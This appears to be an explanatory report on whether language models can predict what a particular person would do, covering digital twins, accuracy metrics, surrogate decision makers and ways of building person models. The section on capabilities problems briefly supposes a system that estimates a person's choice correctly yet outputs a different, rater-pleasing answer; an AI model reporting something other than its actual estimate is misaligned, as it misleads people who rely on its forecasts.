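# Can AI predict what a particular person would do, and will scale solve it?

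## What is being predicted, and why would anyone call it a pure capabilities problem?

Individual-level prediction means estimating how a particular person would answer a question or act in a described situation. Psychologists and economists worked on it long before modern AI, using questionnaires and statistical models. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a record of a real person, such as survey answers, an interview or past choices, and ask it to answer as that person would. Researchers call a model used this way a digital twin.

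Market researchers and social scientists who want to question fewer people care how good digital twins can become. So do some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, because certain alignment proposals rely on a model of what a human would say. One view is that there is little need to worry, because predicting a person is a skill like translating or programming, it is profitable, and larger models will be able to do it.

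### The task

Suppose Ruth works in the accounts department of a building firm and discovers that a colleague has been paying invoices from a supplier that does not exist. Would she report him? A predictor has to estimate P(action | person, situation), the probability that Ruth takes a particular action given who she is and the situation she faces. A probability suits the question better than a yes or no, because whether she reports him might depend on details nobody wrote down.

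In that formula, "person" means a record of the person. A predictor sees only Ruth's record, so two people with identical records get identical forecasts even if one would report the fraud and the other would keep quiet. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) set up the task this way for Chiron, a language model they trained to predict people. The input is a person's record plus a question, and the target is the person's real answer, which the researchers held back.

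### One person and a group

A forecast about a group instead estimates what share of the firm's staff would report the fraud, or how widely their answers would vary. The share is the average of the individual probabilities, (1/N) × Σ P(report | person i, situation), and very different sets of individuals can produce the same average.

One predictor can do better than another on individuals and worse on the group. Suppose the firm has 100 employees, of whom 30 would report, and neither predictor uses any information about Ruth or any other employee. The first answers "no" for everybody. It is right about 70 people, but it forecasts no reports from the group when there would be 30. The second picks 30 employees at random and answers "yes" for those. It gets the group's average and spread exactly right, but on average it is right about only 58 people (9 of the 30 reporters and 49 of the 70 others).

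*Mind the Gaps* (2026) traces the field's move from predicting populations to predicting individuals. It reports that the first studies to use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents checked whether the simulated answers had the right distribution, but did not check them person by person. It adds that better distribution matching can lower accuracy on single responses. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) likewise warns that matching population summaries does not guarantee matching how people differ.

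A model can also score respectably at predicting individuals using only information about their group. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins built from rich personal data reached an average individual-level accuracy of 0.748, on a measure that gives credit for near misses and on which random answers scored 0.629. Twins given only each person's demographics reached 0.746. The difference is well within what chance would produce, which suggests the personal data added almost nothing to accuracy. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern on personality questionnaires, where many models had a low average error even though their predictions stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone.

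*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) represents survey simulation as P(y | x), the distribution of answers y in a demographic group x, which is described by country, age, education and so on. Behavioural simulation is P(aₜ | hₜ), where aₜ is a participant's next action in an experiment and hₜ is that participant's own earlier actions and rewards. The longitudinal task is to forecast a respondent's answer in the 2019 wave of a long-running American survey from the same respondent's answers in earlier waves. Only the behavioural and longitudinal tasks predict from one person's history, so this report counts only those two as individual-level prediction.

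### What Ruth says, what she does, what she would conclude

The question "would Ruth report the fraud?" hides an ambiguity in the word "would".

It may be about her stated choice, which is what she says she would do when someone describes the situation to her. Anyone can observe this by asking. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023), a review of how psychologists study the reporting of wrongdoing, describes the usual method. Participants read a short scenario, imagine themselves in it, and rate how likely they would be to report, for instance from 1 to 6. Such scenarios are quick to write, and a researcher can give Ruth the same one again next month.

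The prediction may instead be about what she actually does when the invoices are on her desk. This can be observed too, but only if the situation arises and somebody records the outcome. Whistleblowing is rare, it happens inside organisations, and those involved have reasons to keep it from researchers. Psychologists therefore ask people to recall past wrongdoing and what they did about it, or have them play economic games in which reporting a rule-breaking "manager" costs the player money. In one laboratory set-up, an experimenter asks participants to advertise a study as "exciting" when they have just heard that it is traumatic, and provides a complaint form and a mailbox for anyone who wants to report him.

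Fischer and Gollwitzer argue that intending to report wrongdoing and actually reporting it are different things, and that researchers should not use one to measure the other. They cite a 2005 meta-analysis in which the two did not necessarily have the same predictors, though each association with actual reporting rested on two to six studies. If that finding holds up, a model could learn exactly which traits go with saying "I would report it" and still use the wrong traits to predict who would report a real fraud. They also knew of no study that had measured people first and then waited to see who became a whistleblower. Such a study would provide the data one would want for predicting what Ruth would do.

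Her idealised choice is what she would conclude in conditions that will not occur, such as after a year of undisturbed reflection with every relevant fact in front of her, so nobody can observe it. The closest substitute is to pay people to think for longer than usual, which quickly gets expensive. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project to predict people's deliberate answers with machine learning, describes one case in which a single label takes five hours. The project therefore collected many quick judgments as noisy proxies, along with a smaller number of slow judgments as the targets for prediction. Researchers can check predictions against those slow judgments, but extending the method from five hours to a year would mean extrapolating beyond any judgments they could check.

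### What a language model learns, and what "scale" means

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in its network, to raise the probability of the word that came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which only continues text.

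People wrote most of the text, so a model can learn some psychology from this procedure even though psychology is not an explicit part of it. Learning something about angry employees, for example, helps it assign better probabilities to the next line of an angry resignation letter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that text is an output of human cognitive processes, so a model that predicts text better also models those outputs better. The essay *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* compares a language model continuing a piece of writing to a person imagining how someone they know would react. Both observations are about what people write, which is closer to stated choice than to actual choice.

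It is simple to use a base model to predict what Ruth would do. A researcher writes out her record, describes the invoices, lists "A: report" and "B: say nothing", and reads off the model's probabilities for A and B as the next word. If these are 0.12 and 0.28, with the rest spread over irrelevant words, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives a 30% chance that she reports.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer. Post-training thus changes the goal from predicting the word somebody wrote to producing an answer that a rater or checker approves, and the approved answer about fraud may not be the one Ruth would give.

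"Scale" means the model's size (its number of weights), the amount of training data, and the compute (the number of calculations used in training). A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates these quantities to the model's error. Ziems and colleagues use the form log(L) ≈ β log(C) + α, where C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives more probability to what really happened. With a hypothetical β of −0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. They found such curves for all three of their tasks, though some subtasks were exceptions.

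"Scale" has also become ambiguous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. "Scale will solve it" can therefore mean that bigger base models will predict Ruth, or that whatever developers do with growing budgets will. The first claim could be true and the second false if post-training makes a model worse at imitating people.

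### What makes something a capabilities problem

The phrase comes from a division of labour in AI safety between alignment and capabilities. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its "knowledge or ability". In his example, an assistant who knew everything about their employer would make fewer mistakes about what the employer wants, and so be a better assistant, but would be no more aligned.

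That division puts predicting what Ruth would do under knowledge and ability. In a capabilities problem, success depends on the system's skill at a task with a checkable result, not on what the system is trying to do. The problem is "pure" if skill alone is enough to solve it.

This definition depends on checking predictions against real answers more than it may seem to. A system could have a good estimate of what Ruth would do and still output something else, say because raters had rewarded it for assuming the best of people. Training and testing can expose that gap when her real answer is available. But if no answer will ever exist, it is hard to tell from outside whether the system predicted badly or reported something other than its prediction, and the label "pure" starts to look doubtful.

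### The argument in premises

The argument below is a reconstruction of the relaxed view. It combines claims that different writers make separately, so it should not be attributed to any one of them.

1. The target is well defined, and data on it exist.
2. Strong incentives exist to hit the target.
3. Tasks with a clear target, data and incentives tend to get solved as models grow.
4. So growth in models will solve individual-level prediction.

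"Solved" cannot mean certainty. It has to mean something like coming close to the best forecast that the available record allows.

Premise 1 looks strong for stated choice. Ye and colleagues trained Chiron's individual predictions on 192,179 records containing more than a million decisions. But 23 of the 29 test domains for those predictions are personality or attitude questionnaires, and the other six involve predicting labels or habits inferred from people's writing. So the abundant data is mostly what people said about themselves. The relevant evidence is how consistently people repeat their own answers, how accurately twins predict those answers, and how much less accurately, if at all, twins predict conduct.

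Premise 2 has a direct and an indirect version. In the direct version, someone pays to train models specifically to predict individuals. Ziems and colleagues expect that if accuracy improves, researchers will have strong incentives to use simulations for pilot studies to save money and time, but they also say that current training decisions don't prioritize social simulation. In the indirect version, companies build larger models for other reasons, and the models get better at predicting Ruth as a side effect. We can test the direct version by looking at spending and products aimed at prediction, and the indirect version by checking whether accuracy about people rises with general ability.

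Jason Wei makes the boldest statement of premise 3 in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, where he claims that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, and the three kinds of choice have these properties to very different degrees.

| Wei's condition | Stated choice | Actual choice | Idealised choice |
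|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes: the answer the person gave | Yes, if the event occurs and someone records it | No: people can dispute which conditions count as ideal |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes, with answers already on file | For logged choices such as purchases; for fraud, perhaps never | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only where large records exist | No |
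| The check is low in noise | Partly: people change their answers | Partly: a rare event gives one outcome per person | No check exists |
| Answers can be ranked by degree | Yes, by the probability given to the real answer | Yes, once the outcome is known | No |

So his claim, even if true, supports the conclusion only for stated choices and for actual choices that are recorded. The direct tests of premise 3 are scaling studies on human data and comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions.

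Sceptics should not rely too heavily on the table either. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* discusses an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, who tied what computers could do to a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning proved them wrong by learning from examples instead. A sceptic would repeat their mistake by arguing that no machine will predict whether Ruth reports a colleague because nobody can spell out what would make her do it. But deep learning still needed examples, and there are none of what Ruth would conclude after a year's reflection.

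## How is accuracy scored, and what should a score be compared with?

If "solved" means coming close to the best forecast the record allows, we cannot judge from a score alone whether a predictor has solved anything. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that an accuracy of 55% would be impressive for predicting movements in a share price but terrible for predicting the movements of the Earth. To interpret a score for predicting people, we need to compare it with the scores that a guesser and the best possible predictor would get.

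### Raw accuracy

Raw accuracy is the share of questions on which the prediction matches the person's real answer. When people answer on a scale, researchers often give credit for near misses, using the formula 1 − |prediction − answer| / (range of the scale). *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the example of a digital twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answered 5. The twin is off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833.

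Credit for near misses makes it easy to score well without any information about the person. A predictor that always answers 4 on that scale never scores below 0.5, because no real answer is more than three points away. Kinzinger and Hartmann note that the model behind the twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* scored 0.748 with rich personal data and 0.734 with no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. So 0.105 of the 0.119 gain over random answers came from the model's general ability to predict how people answer such questions, and only 0.014 came from information about the individual.

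Exact matching has a similar weakness when most people give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients imagined having a stroke and chose between treatments, while a surrogate, someone who might have to decide for them, predicted each choice. When the options were a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time, but always answering "the drug" would have been right 97.5% of the time. When the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right 87% of the time, and always answering "no procedure" would have been right 90.5% of the time.

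The study corrected for this with a statistic called kappa, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often the two sets of answers would match if they were unrelated but kept the same proportions of yes and no. A kappa of zero means the surrogates' answers carried no information about which patients wanted what. In the drug scenario, 97.5% of the surrogates also answered yes, so expected agreement was 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, and kappa was only about 0.18. Across all four scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, while kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

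In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) looked for this problem in research that uses language models as stand-ins for people. They found six papers that compared a model's predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six averaged some measure of error or agreement, but none reported how well one would do by predicting the average human answer for everybody. Ahn and colleagues made that comparison on four public datasets, and predicting the average answer did better than the language model on all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100.

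This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the average answer can only be calculated once other people have answered the question, and the models mostly had no access to those answers. A company testing a new question wouldn't have them either. Still, the average gives the same prediction for everyone, so a twin that scores below it has not shown much skill at predicting individuals.

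### Correlation across people

Correlation across people does not reward predicting the same answer for everyone. It measures whether the people with higher predictions on a question also gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the answers, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* that scored 0.748 on accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.197. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in answers that the predictions account for, which here is about 4%.

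Researchers need to do this separately for each question because almost everybody likes holidays more than queues. A model that has learned this will show a high correlation if someone pools the two questions, even if it cannot tell one person from another. Ahn and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting each question's average from both the answers and the predictions. They also test whether the predictions are specific to individuals by assigning each person's predictions to somebody else in the same study. In one dataset, the predictions accounted for 4.44% of the remaining variance, but never more than 0.036% in 10,000 attempts after the swap. The twins therefore contained some information about individuals, but very little.

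Correlation does not show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. If a model predicts that every employee will donate £30 more to charity than they do, the correlation can be 1 even though every prediction is wrong. The correlation also depends on who is in the sample, because people who differ a lot are easier to rank than people who are nearly alike.

### Log loss

Accuracy and correlation can both be calculated from single best guesses, but we want to know the probability that Ruth will report her colleague. Log loss scores probabilities directly. It is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives Ruth a 30% chance of reporting him gets a loss of 1.20 if she does and 0.36 if she doesn't. A model that gives her a 50% chance gets 0.69 either way.

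A forecaster can't improve its expected log loss by exaggerating. If Ruth's real probability of reporting is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is −p log(q) − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p.

The firm where 30 of the 100 employees would report the fraud shows how the three measures can give different results. Suppose that 40 of the employees have complained to management before. Of those 40, 18 would report the fraud, as would 12 of the other 60. The table compares three invented forecasters and counts any forecast above 50% as a "yes".

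| Forecast | Accuracy | Correlation | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everybody | 70% | None, since the forecast never varies | 0.61 |
| 45% for past complainers, 20% for the rest | 70% | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 95% for past complainers, 5% for the rest | 66% | 0.27 | 1.05 |

The forecaster that says "30% for everybody" and the one that uses the complaints sensibly have the same accuracy, because neither ever gives a probability above 50%. The sensible forecaster and the wildly overconfident one have the same correlation with the outcomes. Log loss differs for all three, and it is much worse for the overconfident forecaster than for a forecast of 50% for everybody.

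Log loss can also mislead, because it can fall mostly through better knowledge of the group. Changing the forecast from 50% to 30% for everybody cuts the loss by 0.08, though the forecaster has learned nothing about any individual. Adding the information about complaints cuts it by about another 0.04. So when a scaling law shows that larger models have a lower loss on human data, those models may not be much better at telling individuals apart.

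A single very bad forecast can also dominate the average, because the loss is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that happens. In one of their experiments, Fudenberg and colleagues instead use the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), which cannot exceed 1.

### Normalised accuracy

People don't always give the same answer when asked a question twice. If Ruth changes one answer in five when a researcher asks again a few weeks later, it seems unfair to expect a model to get all her answers right. Normalised accuracy therefore divides the model's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency.

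The best-known figures come from Twin-2K-500, a survey dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that twins built from it were 71.7% accurate. Their normalised accuracy was about 87.7%, which is their accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency of about 81.7%.

A normalised accuracy should be compared with the score from guessing, which is well above zero, so 0.88 doesn't mean the twins are 88% of the way to a perfect model of the person. Suppose that guessing the most common answer to each question would be right 60% of the time (an illustrative figure). That would give a normalised accuracy of 0.60 / 0.817 ≈ 0.73 without any information about the individual. The participants' own consistency, 81.7%, is 21.7 points above guessing. The twins' accuracy, 71.7%, is 11.7 points above guessing,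 which is 54% of the gap.

### Completeness and irreducible error

Fudenberg and colleagues turn this way of counting into a general measure, which they call completeness:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple guess. The irreducible error is the error of the best possible predictor that uses the same information as the model. Completeness is 0 for a model that does no better than the guess and 1 for a model that matches the best possible predictor.

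They tried the measure on an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich looked at 50 lotteries and said, for each one, what certain payment they would consider just as good. Prospect theory, an influential account of how people treat risk, predicted the answers with an average squared error of 67.38. Predicting each lottery's average payout gave an error of 103.81. To estimate the irreducible error, they used table lookup, which takes the average answer for each lottery in one part of the data and uses it to predict the answers in the rest. Its error was 65.58, and no predictor that sees only the lottery can do much better, so prospect theory's error should be compared with 65.58 rather than zero. Prospect theory's completeness, the share of the possible improvement over the average-payout prediction that it achieved, was therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) ≈ 95%. The completeness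 of expected utility theory, the standard economic account, was 11%.

The same correction can reverse a ranking. In an experiment on simple strategic games, a model of how far ahead players think predicted the wrong move 49% of the time on one set of games and 44% of the time on a second. But the second set was easier to predict, since table lookup had an error of 34% there and 41% on the first. Measured by completeness, the model did slightly better on the first set, with 68% against 67%.

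The word "irreducible" is slightly misleading, because the irreducible error depends on what information the predictor has. In the lottery experiment, the predictor knew the prizes and the odds but not who was answering, so differences in caution between students counted as irreducible error. Prospect theory was 95% complete as an account of the average student, but we can infer almost nothing from that about how well it would predict a particular one. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest grouping the students by their answers to other lotteries or by how long they took to respond, which would lower the irreducible error.

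The irreducible error in predicting Ruth depends on what the predictor knows about her. It is lower for a predictor that has her age, job title and ten years of her emails than for one that has only her age and job title. If a model's error is far above the irreducible error, scale could help directly, because a better model could make much better forecasts from the same record. Once the model is close to that limit, it can improve a lot only with more information about her, which scale doesn't directly provide. Completeness is therefore more useful than accuracy for judging the claim that scale will solve the problem.

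Completeness is hard to calculate for an individual. Table lookup requires many answers for every combination of inputs, which are easy to get when 179 people look at the same lottery. But Ruth's record is unique, and she normally answers each question once. The usual substitute is to ask her the same question twice.

Completeness can also make a theory look better than it is. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) argues that a good theory should rule out patterns that people don't show as well as fit the ones they do, so it reports a separate measure of how restrictive each theory is. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) points out that the standard measure scores only a theory's best-fitting version, and proposes averaging over the versions that the theory allows. Digital twins raise a similar issue, because the researcher has to choose a model, a prompt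 and a format for the person's record. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested 60 combinations of such choices, and the best score among them is likely to overstate the accuracy someone would get if they had to pick one combination in advance.

### Why people can be more predictable than they are consistent

A predictor can be more accurate than a person is consistent, although normalised accuracy uses consistency as the upper limit. Suppose a man chooses coffee 80% of the time and tea 20% of the time, with each choice independent of the last. Two of his choices will match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. But a predictor that always predicts coffee is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68 ≈ 1.18.

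This happens because test-retest consistency is the accuracy of a predictor that copies the person's previous answer. If he happened to have tea last time, it predicts tea, even if he usually has something else. A better predictor would predict his usual choice.

How much this matters for the 0.88 depends on how people's inconsistency is spread across questions. Suppose every question in the dataset had two options, people answered independently each time, and their consistency was 81.7%. They might have a fixed answer to most questions and choose at random on the remaining 37%, in which case no predictor could beat 81.7%. Or they might give their favourite answer about 90% of the time on every question, in which case the best predictor would be right about 90% of the time. With the illustrative 60% for guessing, the twins would have closed 54% of the gap between guessing and the best possible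 predictor in the first case, and 39% in the second.

A retest can also overstate how consistent people are, because they may remember their earlier answers and repeat them. Researchers leave a gap of some weeks to reduce this, but people may change their minds over a long gap, and the result then reflects both random wavering and real change.

Ahn and colleagues, who also use Twin-2K-500, deal with the copying problem more carefully. They took 49 of its questions, subtracted the average answer to each, and used the repeated answers to split the remaining variance into a stable part and noise. About 61.2% was stable, which is the most any predictor could explain, assuming the noise is unrelated to the predictions. The twins explained 5.28%, or about 9% of that maximum.

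The 0.88 and the 9% are both correct, and they describe twins from the same dataset. The 0.88 is normalised accuracy, which counts everything the twin gets right, including what it would get right about anybody, while the 9% reflects only what distinguishes one person from another. The 9% is therefore much more relevant to whether AI can predict a particular person.

### Relatives and patients

Another way to judge a model is to compare it with people who know the person. Medicine has the largest body of evidence, because relatives have to predict what a patient would choose when the patient can no longer speak. Most American states direct doctors to a surrogate, who should make the decision the patient would have made.

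*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a review of 16 studies that tested whether surrogates can predict which treatments patients would want. Researchers asked patients what they would choose in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers, and the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom the law would appoint.

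Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses no information about the patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. On the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

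The surrogates may still have known something about their relatives. The overconfident forecaster in the table above had information about who would report the fraud but scored lower on accuracy than a forecaster with none. A surrogate might know that her father is more willing than most people to accept treatment, but misjudge what most people want. In that case, combining her knowledge with the rule could predict his choices better than either alone.

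More recent reviews give similar numbers. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, found a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of the results between 64% and 75%. It is less clear whether discussing care preferences in advance helps. One 1994 study in that review linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy, but Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites other research that also found none.

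*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. If chance means a coin flip, surrogates' 68% accuracy clearly beats it. The claim is closer to the truth for the stroke scenarios, where kappa was near zero. The article also cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their own preferences unpredictably. A patient who changes one preference may keep all the others, so 70% is not the patients' test-retest consistency, and we shouldn't divide 68% by 70% and conclude that surrogates are nearly perfect.

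Some ethicists have proposed replacing or assisting surrogates with a language model trained on the patient's own messages and other writing. Marchegiani (2026) objects in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the writing contains evidence of what the patient wanted, the doctors can read it themselves, and if it doesn't, the model will at best fall back on patterns in the population. Her argument seems to overlook the possibility that a model could combine many weak clues, none of which would mean much to a doctor reading them one by one. Research on personality suggests that this can work.

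### Friends, spouses and Facebook Likes

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a statistical model's judgments with those of people's friends and relatives. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire and shared which pages they had "Liked" on Facebook. The model learned which Likes went with which traits. Friends and relatives of some of the volunteers rated them on a 10-item questionnaire. The model's judgments correlated 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for the friends and relatives.

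The model improved as it got more Likes. According to *Facebook's Infection*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results, it needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227, enough for the model to beat a parent or sibling but not a spouse.

The comparison favoured the model, which had learned from other volunteers' questionnaires, while the friends had no such training and answered fewer items. Accuracy was also scored against each volunteer's opinion of themselves, so a wife who knows that her husband is less organised than he thinks would lose points for being correct. Youyou and colleagues partly answer this objection by looking at outcomes outside the questionnaire, such as substance use and physical health. The model's judgments predicted these better than the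 friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' own ratings. But a personality score is still far from a prediction of what someone would do about a particular invoice.

Language models can now do something similar with ordinary speech. The University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study of more than 160 people who recorded video diaries or talked about whatever was on their minds. Models such as ChatGPT and Claude read their words and filled in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The university says the models' answers often matched people's self-ratings better than friends' or relatives' ratings do. But it also says the study did not compare the models with friends or family, so the claim presumably rests on how well friends and family did in other studies, with different people and questionnaires.

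In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Ye and colleagues used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages to simulate the volunteer's replies, and asked acquaintances to pick the reply that most plausibly came from the volunteer. The acquaintances served as judges rather than as competitors to the model, so this tests whether a simulation can convince people who know the volunteer. A simulation could pass by getting the tone right and still be wrong about what the volunteer would decide. A more direct comparison would give a language model and a spouse the same new questions about the same person, and score both against what the person then said or did.

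### How well people predict themselves

People seem to be surprisingly bad at predicting their own behavior, at least when it comes to good deeds. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) recounts experiments from *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000), which studied why people think they are kinder than their peers. Before a charity sale, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a daffodil, and the students expected 56% of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43% did. In a laboratory game where players could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% said they would cooperate, and the players predicted that 64% of others would. The actual rate was 61%.

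At most 60% of the students can have predicted correctly whether they would buy a daffodil. That assumes that all of the 43% who bought one had predicted it, and that the 17% who predicted they wouldn't buy one were also right. Predicting "no" for every student would have been right 57% of the time.

The students predicted how their peers would behave as a group, so their forecasts don't show that anyone can predict an individual better than that individual can. A study of voting comes closer to showing this. 90% of the eligible students said they would vote in a coming presidential election. Other students, who had seen some information about each eligible student, such as their interest in the election, predicted that 67% would. Turnout was 61%.

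Self-predictions might be too optimistic overall but still good at separating voters from non-voters. In one of the voting studies, people's forecasts of their own voting correlated 0.51 with whether they voted. Strangers who had five pieces of information about each person did about as well, with a correlation of 0.48. People who know the person well can do better than the person does. Dunning cites research in which roommates and parents predicted how long a student's romance would last more accurately than the student did.

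He thinks this happens because people see how circumstances affect others but believe their own behaviour depends on their intentions. In one experiment, he and a colleague described a research assistant who spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and asked students whether they would help pick them up. The students put their own chance of helping at about 90%, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected the share of other people who help to drop from 72% to 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the share who helped dropped from 50% to 23%. The students were about right on the size of the drop for other people, but did not expect it to apply to themselves.

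A digital twin built from what Ruth says about herself could therefore reproduce her answer to "would you report him?" perfectly and still repeat her mistake about what she would do. Subtracting a fixed amount for optimism would not be enough, because the error varies between people. In a study at a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted a week earlier, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave, on average, as many as they had predicted.

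## How is a learned model of one person built?

A researcher can put information about Ruth in the prompt, which is the text a language model receives along with the question. Further training can instead store the information in the model's weights. A third method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its answers afterwards, using Ruth's real answers to other questions. These methods need very different amounts of data about her and fail in different ways.

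### Describing the person in the prompt

The simplest description is a short profile with, say, Ruth's age, sex, ethnicity and politics. A model given only this profile tends to answer much as it would for anybody. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared twins built from such profiles with a twin that had no information about the person. The profile twins gave the same answer as the uninformed twin 75% of the time, but matched the real people only 61% of the time.

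Their main idea was to replace the profile with a long interview. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewed each for about two hours. The script came from the American Voices Project, a sociological study. It had 99 questions, each with a time limit, and began by asking for the story of the person's life. After each reply, a language model either moved on or made up a follow-up question. An average interview included about 82 follow-ups. To keep track of the conversation, the software kept short notes ("place of birth: New Hampshire") and used them with the last 5,000 characters of the transcript to choose what to ask next.

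The participants then filled in surveys and a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. They repeated all of this two weeks later so the researchers could measure how consistently each person answered and played.

To query a twin, the researchers prompt the model with the whole transcript, in which the participant's side averages about 6,500 words. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer exactly as this person would, up to four survey questions, and the permitted answers. The model picks one permitted answer per question, so software can score the answers. In the original 2024 set-up, OpenAI's GPT-4o first wrote notes on the interview from the viewpoint of experts, then reasoned step by step towards an answer. A 2026 revision uses a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and drops the expert notes.

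A twin could score well by finding the answers in the transcript, so Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. The interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten. For about four in ten, they contained relevant clues. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model had to rely mostly on what it had learned about people in general. Deleting a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy on the survey by only about 2 percentage points, so a fairly small part of the interview seems to provide most of the benefit.

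This method's characteristic weakness is that the twin depends on the person's account of themselves. The interviews did not help with the economic games, where none of the prompted twins predicted people's choices more closely than the average choice did. The twins favoured the most profitable choices too strongly. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how people act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

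### Training on many people's choices

Researchers can train a model specifically to predict human choices, instead of asking an assistant to impersonate someone. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They started with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and continued its training on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. The collection contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026). Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models in the same way.

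Each participant's session becomes one document, which begins with the instructions they received. Then, for each trial, it describes what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. For example, in an experiment where participants learned a rule for sorting shapes, the text for one trial describes a participant seeing a small white triangle, pressing R and learning that R was correct. The median session is about 4,200 tokens (words or fragments of words) long, and the longest is about 44,600.

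Suppose a participant can choose between two slot machines, J and F, and wants to win as many points as possible. The table shows four invented trials. Before each choice, the model reads everything above it and estimates how likely the participant is to choose each machine.

| Trial | New text since the last choice | Model's probability for J | Participant's choice | Probability given to that choice | Loss, −log(p) |
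|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instructions | 0.50 | J | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | "You win 8 points." | 0.80 | J | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 3 | "You win 2 points." | 0.60 | F | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 | "You win 5 points." | 0.30 | F | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The log loss is the average of the last column, about 0.55. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.69, so the model did somewhat better than chance. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

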